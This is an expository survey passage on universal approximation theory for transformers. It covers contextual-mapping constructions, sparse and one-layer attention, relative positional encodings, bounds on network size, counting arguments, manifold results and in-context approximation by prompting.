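The construction applies one selective shift for each grid value, in increasing order, with thresholds 0.125 on either side of the value. Each shift is multiplied by $1/\delta=4$. A final layer adds $1/\delta^3=64$ times the current maximum to both tokens. This is what happens to two different inputs that both contain 0.75:

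| Attention layer | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $[0.25,\ 0.75]$ | $[0,\ 0.75]$ |
| Shift tokens equal to 0 | $[0.25,\ 0.75]$ | $[3,\ 0.75]$ |
| Shift tokens equal to 0.25 | $[2.25,\ 0.75]$ | $[3,\ 0.75]$ |
| Shift tokens equal to 0.5 | $[2.25,\ 0.75]$ | $[3,\ 0.75]$ |
| Shift tokens equal to 0.75 | $[2.25,\ 6.75]$ | $[3,\ 9.75]$ |
| Add 64 times the maximum | $[434.25,\ 438.75]$ | $[627,\ 633.75]$ |

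In the first input, the token 0.25 increases by $4\times(0.75-0.25)=2$. The maximum is now 2.25 and the minimum is 0.75, so the token 0.75 increases by $4\times(2.25-0.75)=6$. In the second input, the token 0.75 increases by $4\times(3-0.75)=9$. It ends as 438.75 in the first input and 633.75 in the second.

No other pair produces these numbers. After the shifts, the six pairs of different grid values have maxima 3.25, 3.5, 3.75, 6.5, 6.75 and 9.75. These are at least 0.25 apart, so multiplying them by 64 puts them at least 16 apart. All the shifted tokens are below 16, so the final numbers for different pairs cannot overlap.

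With two tokens, the shifts alone would distinguish the contexts, but with three the last layer is necessary. In both $[0, 0.25, 0.75]$ and $[0, 0.5, 0.75]$, the first token moves from 0 to 3, because its shift depends only on the maximum and the minimum. The largest tokens end up different, at 42.75 and 39.75, so the last layer separates the first tokens by adding a multiple of this maximum to every token.

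The lookup uses one feed-forward layer for each code. Suppose the target function returns 10 for the token 0.75 in the first context and −5 in the second. One layer adds $10-438.75$ to any number within 0.125 of 438.75, and another adds $-5-633.75$ to any number within 0.125 of 633.75. These layers make up most of the network, and the next section counts them.

When each token has several numbers, the proof first combines them into one number, treating them as its digits. With $\delta=0.25$ and two numbers per token, the token $(0.5, 0.75)$ becomes $0.5+4\times0.75=3.5$. Each of the 16 possible tokens maps to a different multiple of 0.25 from 0 to 3.75, and the shifts then work as before.

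### From hardmax back to softmax

Real transformers use softmax, which approaches hardmax when the scores are large. In the layer that shifts tokens equal to 0.25, the first head should return the maximum, 0.75, to the token 0.25. The two scores are 0.03 and 0.09, so softmax weights the two tokens almost equally and returns 0.508. If we multiply the scores by 100, it returns 0.749.

Even an error of 0.001 at this point is too large, because the later layers multiply it by 4, by 4 again and by 64, which brings it to about 1, and the lookup tolerates only 0.125. The weights must therefore be much larger, and they grow further as the grid becomes finer.

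The rounding and the lookup also use activations with jumps, but ReLU is continuous. Four ReLU units can approximate each of these activations by replacing its jumps with steep ramps, which is why the theorem has four hidden units. An input that lands on a ramp gets a value between two grid points, and the later layers may then produce a completely wrong output. Steeper ramps reduce the share of such inputs but do not eliminate them.

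Without positional encodings, there is a second group of bad inputs, those in which both tokens have the same value. The maximum then equals the minimum, so nothing shifts. The input $[0.5, 0.5]$ ends as $[32.5, 32.5]$, well below the smallest code for two different values, and the network is built to return 0 there, whatever the target is. This affects 4 of the 16 cells in the example. With a grid step of 0.01, it affects 1% of the cells.

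Both groups shrink as the grid gets finer and the ramps get steeper, so the $L^p$ error can be made as small as we like, even though the maximum error can stay large.

Positional encodings make equal tokens distinct. The proof adds 0 to the first token, 1 to the second and so on, so $[0.5, 0.5]$ becomes $[0.5, 1.5]$. The reordered inputs $[0.25, 0.75]$ and $[0.75, 0.25]$ become $[0.25, 1.75]$ and $[0.75, 1.25]$, which are no longer reorderings of each other, so the network can treat them differently.

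Trained transformers probably don't work like this. Yun and colleagues believe that transformers of fixed, practical depth may be unable to compute exact contextual mappings. They tested whether it matters how a layer mixes tokens by training versions of BERT, a 12-layer language model, with layers that need less computation in place of attention. With averaging, the model predicted 28% of hidden words correctly, compared with 63% for attention. With convolutions, which mix nearby tokens using fixed weights, it reached 60%, although a single convolution does not compute a contextual mapping either. So averaging seems to lose something important, but the experiment gives little support to the exact mechanism in the proof.

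### Attention with fewer connections

Ordinary attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, a million scores for a sequence of 1,000. Designers of models for long texts often let each token attend to only a few others. Yun, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *O(n) Connections are Expressive Enough*, proved that such sparse transformers are still universal if the pattern of connections satisfies these conditions:

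- Every token attends to itself.
- A chain of direct connections runs through all the tokens.
- After some finite number of layers, information from every token can reach every other token.

We cannot drop the last condition. If the first token never attends to the second, directly or through intermediate tokens, its output cannot depend on the second.

In the star pattern, one relay token attends to all the others, and each of the others attends to itself, its neighbours and the relay. With 1,000 tokens and one neighbour on each side, that makes 4,996 connections, compared with a million in full attention. Information can pass from any token to any other in two steps, through the relay.

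The proof has to change because one layer can no longer give a token the maximum of the whole sequence. The new proof uses positional encodings that make the shifts happen one after another along the chain, then several layers that spread the final maximum to all tokens. As in the 2019 theorem, the transformer has two heads of size 1 and four hidden units, the sequence length is fixed, the error is measured in $L^p$, and the number of blocks may grow.

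Universal attention patterns can still perform very differently at a given depth. In a 2020 paper, Yun and colleagues tested models on copying a string of 127 symbols. With four attention layers, the star pattern reached 84% accuracy, while a pattern in which tokens attend both to neighbours and to distant tokens at regular intervals reached 100%. Yun and colleagues suggest that the star pattern does badly because copying requires attending to distant tokens, and its tokens, apart from the relay, attend only to their neighbours.

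### One attention layer

The 2019 proof uses more attention layers as the grid gets finer. Alberti, Dern and colleagues (2023), in *Sumformer*, showed that one is enough, through a different way to summarise a context. Their network computes

$$\Sigma=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\phi(x_k),\qquad \text{output at position } i=\psi(x_i,\Sigma).$$

Feed-forward layers compute $\phi$ for each token, a single attention layer adds up the results, and more feed-forward layers compute $\psi$. If all keys and queries in the attention layer are the same, all scores are equal, so softmax gives each token the share $1/n$. The head then returns the average, which a weight can scale to the sum.

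Averaging failed in the earlier example because it used only the tokens themselves. If $\phi$ also outputs each token's square, the sums of squares are 1.25 for $[0.5, 0, 1]$ and 0.875 for $[0.5, 0.25, 0.75]$, so the summaries differ. When a sequence is three single numbers, the sums of their first, second and third powers determine the three values but not their order.

In general this takes $\binom{n+d}{d}-1$ sums, and the columns must be wide enough to hold them all. For $n=3$ and $d=1$, that is 3 sums. For 1,000 tokens with two numbers each, it is 501,500. The number of sums does not depend on the tolerance, but the feed-forward layers that approximate $\phi$ and $\psi$ must get wider as the tolerance shrinks. With these widths, the theorem guarantees uniform approximation of continuous permutation-equivariant targets. Alberti and colleagues also describe a construction with only one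 sum, but its number of feed-forward layers grows exponentially with $n$ and $d$.

This proof needs attention only to compute a sum, so it also works for kinds of attention that take less computation. The same paper uses it to prove universality for Linformer and Performer, which avoid computing all the pairwise scores.

In *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?*, Kajitsuka and Sato (2023) proved that one attention layer with softmax and a single head can compute a contextual mapping, but one attention layer with hardmax cannot.

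The sequences $[0, 0.2, 0.8, 1]$ and $[0, 0.4, 0.6, 1]$ show how hardmax and softmax attention differ. A hardmax head returns the maximum, the minimum or, if all scores are equal, the average. These are 1, 0 and 0.5 for both sequences, so any number of heads will give the token 1 the same result in both. Softmax gives every token some weight. If the query, key and value weights all equal 1, the result for the token 1 is 0.662 in the first sequence and 0.627 in the second.

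Kajitsuka and Sato prove that the softmax results for different sequences differ, but the guaranteed gap can be tiny. Their lemma requires well-separated scores, and the gap it then guarantees for four tokens is below 0.00000006. In the full theorem, the guaranteed gap shrinks exponentially with the fourth power of the number of distinct tokens. Real gaps may be larger, but a proof of this kind assumes that later layers can tell apart numbers that 32-bit arithmetic might treat as equal.

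Their universal approximator has a feed-forward network that rounds the inputs, the single attention layer, and a feed-forward network that does the lookup. The two feed-forward networks may grow, and the error is again measured in $L^p$. They add that the contextual mapping extends fairly easily to masked attention, which language models use.

### Attention without feed-forward layers

In all these proofs, feed-forward layers do the rounding and the lookup. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention*, proved that attention can do both too. Two multi-head attention layers with linear maps and no feed-forward layers can approximate any continuous sequence-to-sequence function on a compact domain to any desired accuracy. One attention layer followed by a softmax can do the same.

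The key step is to show that attention can imitate ReLU. A simple case makes this plausible. Let a head choose between the values 0 and $x$, with scores 0 and $\lambda x$. It returns

$$\frac{x}{1+e^{-\lambda x}},$$

which gets close to $\max(0,x)$ as $\lambda$ grows. With $\lambda=10$, the input 1 gives 0.99995 and the input −1 gives −0.00005. Once attention can produce ReLU units, it can reproduce approximators built from them. The approximation improves as the number of heads grows, as Abbasi and Hooshmand note in their survey.

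*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (2025) reduces the design further, to one single-head attention layer with linear maps and no positional encodings. The result holds for both uniform and $L^p$ error. Since the numbers of layers and heads are fixed, only the linear maps and the size of their weights can grow.

It is hard to credit universality to any one part of the transformer, because Alberti and colleagues' proof relies very little on attention and Hu and colleagues' proof doesn't rely on feed-forward layers at all.

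### A general condition

Each of the proofs above builds a network for a particular kind of attention. *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition, called token distinguishability, that covers many kinds at once. For any finite set of sequences in which no token repeats within a sequence, some stack of attention layers must give every token a different vector in each sequence, except where the architecture's own symmetry makes two sequences equivalent.

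This condition is close to a contextual mapping. If it holds and the feed-forward layers are of the usual nonlinear kind, the transformer is universal in $L^p$ error for targets that share its symmetry. The theorem assumes that each token is represented by at least two numbers.

For most kinds of attention, it is enough to check pairs of sequences instead of every finite set. Softmax attention, for example, is an analytic function of its weights, meaning a smooth function that has a power series around every point. Unless an analytic function is zero everywhere, the points where it is zero have no volume. So if some weights distinguish the tokens of a given pair of sequences, all weights do except a set of zero volume. A finite set of sequences has finitely many pairs, so the exceptions for all pairs together still have zero volume, which leaves weights that work for every pair at once.

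Some weights therefore work for all pairs at once. Swapping the quantifiers is valid here because almost all weights work for each pair, though it is usually a mistake.

With this method, Cheng and colleagues re-proved the universality of ordinary transformers and Performer with a single attention layer, without the query threshold $b$ of the 2019 proof. They also simplified the condition for sparse attention, which now requires only that every token can reach every other token. The number of attention layers needed equals the number of steps this takes, which is two for the star pattern, and no longer grows with the grid. In all of these results, the number of feed-forward layers may grow without limit.

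The condition also shows how universality can fail. If a token's vector stays constant over a whole region of inputs for every choice of attention weights, the feed-forward layers cannot recover the lost information. The framework leaves out layer normalisation, as Yun and colleagues did. The shortcut with pairs does not cover non-analytic attention formulas.

### Relative positions

The transformers in the 2019 theorem add a different vector to the token at each position. Many models instead use relative positional encoding, which adds a number $b_{ij}$ to the attention score between tokens $i$ and $j$, usually depending on the distance between them. Designers like it because it tends to work better on sequences longer than those in training.

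Luo, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Your Transformer May Not be as Powerful as You Expect* that transformers with relative encodings of this kind are not universal at any depth or width. Their counterexample is an input of identical tokens, such as "a a a". Softmax always produces attention weights that add up to 1, so each position receives a weighted average of identical vectors, which is that same vector. The feed-forward layer treats all positions alike, so the columns are still identical after every block.

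Now let the target be 1 at the first position and 0 at the others. The transformer must return the same number $c$ at every position, and $c$ is at least $\tfrac12$ away from 1 or from 0. Multiplying the target by 1,000 makes this minimum error 1,000 times as large. The argument holds for any numbers $b_{ij}$ inside the softmax, including ones that depend on the input, so it covers the relative encodings of the language models T5 and Transformer-XL.

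The counterexample concerns only the worst-case error at inputs where all tokens are the same. These inputs have zero volume among tables of real numbers, so the counterexample does not rule out a small $L^p$ error. Cheng and colleagues found that most sparse patterns are universal in $L^p$ error without any positional encoding, because the pattern itself tells the positions apart. The shares in those transformers also add up to 1, so the transformers fail on "a a a" in the same way and are not universal in worst-case error.

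For text, though, "a a a" can matter as much as any other input. Putting a special marker before the text avoids the problem, because the tokens are then no longer all identical and distance to the marker can distinguish positions.

Luo and colleagues proved that attention with relative encodings gives a universal approximator if it can reproduce a simple form of ordinary softmax attention and if, for some setting of its weights, the attention shares add up to a different total at each position. They changed the architecture to meet both conditions by multiplying each share by a trainable number that depends only on the relative position of the two tokens, which adds $2n-1$ parameters per head.

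For "a a a", suppose every share is $\tfrac13$ and the new numbers are 1 for the token itself and earlier tokens and 0 for later ones. The totals are then $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac23$ and 1, so the three positions receive different vectors and later layers can treat them differently. As in the 2019 theorem, two heads of size 1 and four hidden units are enough for the repair theorem, and the number of blocks may grow. Both theorems measure error in $L^p$, which is weaker than the measure used in the counterexample.

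Luo and colleagues also trained three-layer models to output the position of each token in random sequences of 128 tokens. The model with T5's relative encoding stayed below 60% accuracy, and the repaired version reached 100%. Random sequences almost never consist of one repeated token, so the counterexample alone does not explain this gap. The relative encoding may make the task hard to learn at this size. The repair also reduced Transformer-XL's perplexity on a standard language-modelling test from 24.0 to 23.2, and added about 4,000 parameters to a model of 151 million. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text.

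## Bounds on size: how large the approximating network must be

The existence proofs put no limit on the size of the approximating network. An approximation rate gives a formula for the size that is sufficient, or necessary, to reach a given tolerance. In the worst case, the required size of a transformer grows exponentially with the number of values in the input. It grows more slowly if the target changes smoothly or if the inputs fill only a small part of the space.

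### Counting the lookup layers

Nearly all of the network in the 2019 construction is the final lookup of outputs. With $n$ tokens of $d$ numbers each and a grid step of $\delta$, the grid has $(1/\delta)^{dn}$ cubes, and the lookup needs about one feed-forward layer for each token of each cube. If reordering the tokens only reorders the outputs, the $n!$ orderings of a sequence can share their layers, so Yun and colleagues arrive at a number of blocks of order

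$$\frac{n\,(1/\delta)^{dn}}{n!}.$$

For eight tokens of four numbers each and a step of 0.1, the grid has $10^{32}$ cubes. Since $8!$ is 40,320, the formula gives about $2\times10^{28}$ blocks for the lookup. For targets without permutation symmetry, the lookup takes about $8\times10^{32}$ layers. Both figures leave out constant factors. The rounding takes 44 feed-forward layers, and the contextual mapping takes 10,001 attention layers.

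Such a block has about 70 weights when $d=4$, so even the smaller network has more than $10^{30}$ weights, over $10^{18}$ times as many as a trillion-weight model. The smaller network is also not very accurate. In 32 dimensions, a cube with sides of 0.1 has a diagonal of 0.57. A target whose slope never exceeds 1 can change by up to 0.57 within a cube, but the network returns one value for the whole cube.

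### Why other networks cannot avoid the exponential

Yun and colleagues argue that the exponential growth is unavoidable if we assume only that the target is continuous. A continuous function can take any value at the centre of one cube, whatever its values at the neighbouring centres. A network class that can approximate all such functions must therefore be able to store a separate output for every cube, and the number of outputs is of the same order as the number of weights in the paper's construction.

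This argument assumes that one weight stores one value, but a weight with many digits can store several. Kajitsuka and Sato proved in 2025, as cited by He and colleagues, that transformers can memorise $N$ sequences of length $n$ with about $\sqrt{nN}$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the $10^{32}$ cubes above, this reduces the number of weights from $8\times10^{32}$ to about $3\times10^{16}$, which is still 30,000 trillion.

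Counting bits instead of weights, as Yarotsky did for networks of fixed size, removes the loophole. A network with $P$ weights of $b$ bits each has $2^{Pb}$ possible settings, so its architecture can compute at most $2^{Pb}$ different functions. We can then construct a large set of targets that are all far apart from each other:

1. Cut the 32-dimensional domain into cells 0.25 wide. With four cells along each side, there are $4^{32}$ of them, or about $1.8\times10^{19}$.
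2. In each cell, place a tent that is 0 at the edges and either 0.125 or −0.125 at the centre.
3. Every choice of up or down for each cell gives a different continuous target, and none of these targets has a slope above 1.

Any two of these targets differ by 0.25 at the centre of some cell, so by the triangle inequality no function is within 0.1 of both. The class therefore needs a different function for each target, and distinguishing that many functions takes at least $1.8\times10^{19}$ bits. That is about two million times the number of bits in a trillion 8-bit weights. The argument applies to every architecture because it depends only on the number of bits.

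*Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) gives a sharp version of this argument using metric entropy, the logarithm of the number of functions needed to come within a given tolerance of every function in a set. The paper determines the exact rate at which ReLU networks with bounded weights can approximate Hölder functions in worst-case error. Letting the weights grow polynomially with the width does not improve the rate, and no other function class of similar capacity can do better.

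This exponential growth is usually called the curse of dimensionality. Lai and Sun (2026) mention transformers that overcome it by replacing the activation functions in the feed-forward layers (*Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets*). Like the fixed-size feedforward networks with special activations, such designs can reduce the number of weights but not the total number of bits needed to specify them.

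### Smoother targets need smaller networks

The set of all continuous functions has no approximation rate. However fine the grid, some continuous target changes wildly within a single cube. To get a rate, we have to restrict the targets, usually by a Hölder condition:

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le K\,\|x-y\|^{\alpha},\qquad 0<\alpha\le1.$$

With $\alpha=1$, this condition limits the slope, and smaller values of $\alpha$ allow more abrupt changes. For example, the square root, which is infinitely steep at 0, satisfies the condition on $[0,1]$ with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ but not with $\alpha=1$. To keep the change within a cube below $\varepsilon$, the step must be of order $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$, so the number of cubes is of order $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$.

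He et al. proved that this many transformer blocks of fixed width are enough for $\alpha\le1$, with error measured in $L^2$. Their network keeps softmax, ReLU and all skip connections but has no layer normalisation. They also proved that at least about $\varepsilon^{-dn/(4\alpha)}$ blocks are necessary, which they believe is the first lower bound for transformers. For $dn=32$, $\alpha=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the required number therefore lies between $10^8$ and $10^{32}$, again ignoring constants.

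The lower bound uses the VC dimension, the largest number of points at which a class of functions can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. The argument is simplest for worst-case error, where a class that approximates all the tent functions must be able to produce every pattern of signs at the centres. Its VC dimension is therefore at least the number of cells, which is of order $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$. A theorem of Anthony and Bartlett bounds the VC dimension from above by roughly the square of the number of arithmetic operations times the square of the number of weights. In a transformer with $D$ blocks of fixed width, both numbers are proportional to $D$, so the VC dimension is at most of order $D^4$. Hence $D$ must be at least of order $\varepsilon^{-dn/(4\alpha)}$.

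The gap between $10^8$ and $10^{32}$ comes more from the proofs than from transformers themselves. He et al. consider the $D^4$ estimate of the VC dimension too loose. Since the VC dimension is at least of order $D^2$, a better estimate could raise the lower bound to at most $\varepsilon^{-dn/(2\alpha)}$, or $10^{16}$ in the example. Kajitsuka and Sato's result on memorisation suggests that the upper bound is too high, at least if weights may have many digits.

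In *Approximation Bounds for Transformer Networks with Application to Regression*, Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2025) had already obtained the exponent $dn/\alpha$ for $\alpha\le1$, counting weights in a network with a fixed number of layers. Their bound holds for both $L^p$ and uniform error, but their transformers have no skip connections around the feed-forward layers. They used the bound to estimate errors in regression, where the network learns the target from noisy examples.

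These networks return a constant on each cube, so they don't benefit if the target is smoother than $\alpha=1$. Suppose the target is $x^2$ on $[0,1]$ and the cubes are intervals of width 0.1. On the last interval the target rises from 0.81 to 1, so the best constant has a maximum error of 0.095, compared with 0.00125 for the best straight line. A network that computes a polynomial on each cube can use much larger cubes for the same accuracy.

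Lai and Sun built such a transformer. Suppose the target has $s$ continuous derivatives, the last of which satisfies a Hölder condition with exponent $\lambda$, and let $\gamma=s+\lambda$ measure its smoothness. For example, a target whose slope changes at a limited rate has $\gamma=2$. They proved that about $\varepsilon^{-dn/\gamma}$ weights are enough, for both average and uniform error. With $dn=32$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, going from $\gamma=1$ to $\gamma=2$ reduces the number from $10^{32}$ to $10^{16}$. The network has $n$ attention layers, and only the feed-forward layers grow as the tolerance shrinks.

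The exponent describes how fast the network's size grows as the tolerance shrinks, but their explicit constants show that the network can be enormous even when the exponent is small. For targets with $\gamma=32$ and eight tokens of four numbers, the exponent falls to 1, yet the first attention layer has about $10^{19}$ heads. That is the number of terms in a polynomial of degree 31 in 32 variables, to within a factor of 13. Bounding the uniform error multiplies the number of heads by a further $3^{32}$, or about $2\times10^{15}$.

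He et al. wrote in May 2026 that computing piecewise polynomials in standard transformers is a common obstacle. Lai and Sun had found a way around it three months earlier, but in a network without skip connections around the feed-forward layers, so the two papers use "standard" for slightly different architectures.

### A claim that transformers cannot approximate smooth functions

Other researchers reached nearly the opposite conclusion about smoothness. Nath, Khadilkar and Bhattacharyya (2024), in *Transformers are Expressive, But Are They Expressive Enough for Regression?*, state that they prove that transformer encoders "cannot approximate smooth functions". (An encoder is a transformer in which every token can attend to the whole sequence.)

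Their theorem bounds the grid step that a piecewise-constant function can have if it is to approximate a target with a continuous first derivative to within an $L^p$ error of $\varepsilon$. Steeper targets need smaller steps. Nath and colleagues then put this step into the layer count of the 2019 construction. In their example, with one number per token, a slope of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, the step is at most 0.2 and the number of layers grows like $n\cdot5^n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. For ten tokens that is about 100 million layers.

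This count is the number of layers that one particular construction uses, and another transformer may need far fewer. For example, the function that returns its input unchanged has a slope of 1, so the same calculation would give about 100 million layers for ten tokens. But one block with all its weights set to zero computes this function exactly. Lai and Sun's theorem also shows that the count is not a general requirement, since the exponent in their bounds falls as the target function gets smoother.

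Nath and colleagues also trained transformers with up to 15 layers on formulas with logarithms, exponentials and polynomials. They counted an output as a failure unless the correct answer was closer to it than any other answer in the test set. About 80% of outputs failed, compared with about 30% when a model had only to choose among five classes. These rates are hard to compare because a random guess among the 20,000 test examples would fail about 99.995% of the time on the first task, while a random guess on the second would fail 80% of the time. Nath and colleagues recognised that the measure is strict and also counted an output as correct if the right answer was among the $k$ closest, but this did not remove the gap.

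The failure rate fell steadily with added layers, which fits any theory in which larger networks approximate better. A poor result after training does not show that no good weights exist.

### Inputs near a low-dimensional surface

The bounds so far apply when any point of the domain can be an input, but real inputs may occupy only a small part of it. For example, if all 32 input numbers are always equal, the inputs lie on the diagonal. With a step of 0.1, the diagonal passes through only 10 of the $10^{32}$ cubes, and the network has to be correct only on those.

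The general version of this idea uses a manifold, a curved surface on which a few coordinates locate each point. The number of coordinates, $k$, is the intrinsic dimension. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) considered targets on a compact manifold that satisfy a Hölder condition with $\alpha\le1$. They proved that a transformer with about $\varepsilon^{-k/\alpha}$ weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, can approximate such a target with uniform error below $\varepsilon$ on the manifold. The number of blocks depends on $k$ but not on $\varepsilon$, so the weights added as $\varepsilon$ shrinks come from more attention heads and internal tokens.

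For $\alpha=1$, halving the tolerance multiplies the number of weights by $2^k$. This factor is about 33,000 for an intrinsic dimension of $k=15$ and more than four billion for a full 32-dimensional domain. The theorem gives no guarantee for inputs off the manifold.

The number of input values can still affect the constants. In *Dimension-independent Approximations on Low-dimensional Manifolds using Transformers*, Shi and Labate (2026) removed this dependence. Their network first compresses the input with a single linear map that nearly preserves distances on the manifold. The error is then at most $CN^{-\alpha/k_e}$, where the constant $C$ does not depend on the number of input values, $N$ sets the network's resolution, and $k_e$ depends on the manifold's dimension and geometry. When Shi and Labate placed the same circle in spaces of 2 to 512 dimensions, the measured error hardly changed.

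Both manifold results replace softmax with ReLU attention, which uses positive scores directly and sets negative ones to zero. Shi and Labate explain that this lets a token ignore another token completely, which softmax does not allow. The theorems therefore apply to a modified version of the architecture that real language models use.

Havrilla and Liao also estimated the intrinsic dimension of text by running it through trained models and measuring how the final-layer token vectors are spread out. The estimates ranged from about 13 to 20, depending on the model and the length of the text. Even at a dimension of 15, a tolerance of 0.1 would require about $10^{15}$ weights, ignoring constant factors. The estimates also describe a trained model's vectors for individual tokens, which may be quite different from the space of possible texts.

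Their theory predicts that, when $\alpha=1$, the squared error falls with the number of weights $N$ like $N^{-2/k}$. They list observed exponents of 0.076 for GPT-2 and 0.34 for Chinchilla, which would correspond to intrinsic dimensions $k$ of about 26 and 6. Neither is in the estimated range, so the evidence for this explanation of model size is weak. The corresponding prediction for the amount of training data did better, coming within 0.02 of the observed exponents on three datasets.

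Low dimension can also be a property of the target. In *Approximation and Estimation Ability of Transformers for Sequence-to-Sequence Functions*, Takakura and Suzuki (2023) proved that transformers can avoid the curse of dimensionality, even when the input has infinitely many dimensions, for targets with anisotropic smoothness, meaning that they are much smoother in some directions than in others. For instance, if only four of 32 input numbers noticeably affect the output, a grid with ten steps in each of those four directions needs only 10,000 cells.

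The table collects the main bounds, with $dn$ for the number of input values and $k$ for the intrinsic dimension.

| Source | Targets | Error | Size, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | Continuous | $L^p$, finite $p$ | $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ blocks are enough for step $\delta$, or $n!$ times fewer with the symmetry |
| He and colleagues | Hölder, $\alpha\le1$ | $L^2$ | $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ blocks are enough, $\varepsilon^{-dn/(4\alpha)}$ are necessary |
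| Jiao and colleagues | Hölder, $\alpha\le1$ | $L^p$ and uniform | $\varepsilon^{-dn/\alpha}$ weights are enough |
| Lai and Sun | Any smoothness $\gamma>0$ | $L^p$ and uniform | $\varepsilon^{-dn/\gamma}$ weights are enough |
| Havrilla and Liao | Hölder, $\alpha\le1$, on a manifold | Uniform on the manifold | $\varepsilon^{-k/\alpha}$ weights are enough |
| Nath and colleagues | Continuous first derivative | $L^p$, finite $p$ | $n(1/\delta)^{dn}$ layers, wrongly taken as necessary |

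### For text, every target is a finite table

A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and inputs of at most 1,000 tokens has about $10^{5000}$ possible inputs. Any target function on these inputs can be written as a table with one row per input.

A large enough network can reproduce any finite table, so for text of bounded length an approximating network almost trivially exists, and the main question is how large it must be. One size is enough for all tables with the same number of rows, although with the usual activations no single size is enough for all continuous functions on a continuous domain.

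Counting answers this for arbitrary tables. An input of $n$ bits has $2^n$ possible values, and a yes-or-no function assigns one of two answers to each, so there are $2^{2^n}$ such functions. With 2 bits there are 4 rows and 16 functions. Since $P$ weights of $b$ bits give at most $2^{Pb}$ functions, covering all the tables requires

$$Pb\ge2^n.$$

A trillion 8-bit weights contain $8\times10^{12}$ bits, so an architecture with that many weights can compute at most $2^{8\times10^{12}}$ different functions. There are $2^{2^{43}}$ yes-or-no functions of 43 bits, and $2^{43}$ is about $8.8\times10^{12}$. The architecture can therefore compute at most one in $2^{790\text{ billion}}$ of them. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is about 16.6 bits, so 43 bits are fewer than three tokens.

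Ten times as many weights would raise the limit only from 43 bits to 47, while each additional token multiplies the number of rows by 100,000.

Allowing approximation does not reduce the required size much either. If the answers are 0 and 1, a network whose error is always below $\tfrac12$ gives the exact table after rounding. If the network may instead be wrong on 10% of the rows, each function it computes matches every table that differs from it in at most a tenth of the rows. There are at most $2^{0.47\cdot2^n}$ such tables, so covering all the tables still takes about $0.53\cdot2^n$ bits. A trillion 8-bit weights are therefore too few to cover every table on 44-bit inputs.

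The limit applies to any program or table that fits in the same amount of memory, so it is not specific to transformers. It does mean that no network people can build is universal in the sense of the theorems.

### Useful targets are not arbitrary tables

Almost all of the tables in the counting argument are useless. Most have no pattern, and the shortest way to describe one is to list its 8.8 trillion rows. The functions people care about, by contrast, have a great deal of structure, and some of them need very few weights.

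Parity is an example. The task is to decide whether the number of ones among 43 bits is odd. Its table has 8.8 trillion rows, but if $s$ is the sum of the bits, the correct answer is

$$\max(0,s)+2\sum_{j=1}^{42}(-1)^j\max(0,s-j).$$

The formula gives $2-2=0$ for $s=2$ and $3-4+2=1$ for $s=3$. It is a network with one hidden layer of 43 ReLU units and fewer than 2,000 weights, and it is exact on every row.

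Approximation theorems that avoid the curse of dimensionality all rely on some structure of this kind. In *Universal Regular Conditional Distributions*, Kratsios (2021) quotes a description of the usual strategy as restricting the targets more and more as the input dimension increases. He also considers asking for a good approximation only near a finite training set, which always avoids the curse and which he regards as more realistic. But this leaves open what the network does on inputs unlike the training examples.

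Counting proves that most tables need enormous networks, but it does not show whether translation or chess is among them. A good upper bound for a particular task requires a separate argument, such as one based on an explicit network or a short program that a network can simulate.

The reply also means that the optimistic view depends on tasks having compact solutions that transformers can express, which universality theorems do not establish for any task. The human brain has limited size and does not store a table with $10^{5000}$ rows, so it is plausible that networks of manageable size exist for tasks that people can do. But this gives no estimate of how many weights a transformer would need.

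## Proofs about one frozen transformer controlled by its input

One fixed function can contain many others if we can choose part of its input. For example, each choice of $p_1$ and $p_2$ in $F(p_1,p_2,x)=p_1+p_2x$ gives a different straight line in $x$. A frozen transformer can work the same way, with the prompt in the role of $p_1$ and $p_2$. The two-target argument still holds, but it only shows that the model can't give two different outputs for the same prompt and the same $x$.

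Petrov (2025), in *Universal In-context Approximation*, his doctoral thesis, turned this idea into a definition. An architecture is a universal in-context approximator for a set of targets if it has weights $\theta$ such that, for every target $f$ in the set and every $\varepsilon>0$, some prompt $P$ gives

$$\sup_x\|T_\theta(P,x)-f(x)\|\le\varepsilon.$$

These proofs fix the weights before choosing the target function and the error tolerance, so the weights cannot depend on either. A smaller error requires a longer prompt instead of a larger network.

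The first proof, by Wang and colleagues in 2023, does not meet the definition. As Petrov describes it, they cut the inputs and outputs into a grid, listed every function on that grid, and used the 2019 construction of Yun and colleagues to build a transformer that takes a code for one of these functions and a query, and returns the function's value at that query. Because they had to choose the grid before the weights, their frozen transformer approximates every target, but only to one tolerance. A smaller tolerance needs a different, deeper network.

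Results also depend on what counts as a prompt. A soft prompt supplies real-valued vectors only before the first layer, whereas a prefix supplies them at every attention layer. Every typed prompt corresponds to a soft prompt, and every soft prompt to a prefix, but not the other way around. So typed text cannot do anything that a prefix cannot, and a proof that some prefix works does not show that any text would.

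### A prefix as a list of examples

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, proved that one frozen attention head can approximate any continuous function on a sphere if we may choose its prefix. The head computes

$$h(x)=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\,x\cdot a_k}\,b_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{\lambda\,x\cdot a_k}}.$$

The vectors $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are control points on the sphere, and $b_k$ is the output the head should give near $a_k$. The output at $x$ is an average of the $b_k$, with the most weight on those whose control points are closest to $x$. The number $\lambda$ sets how quickly the weight decreases with distance.

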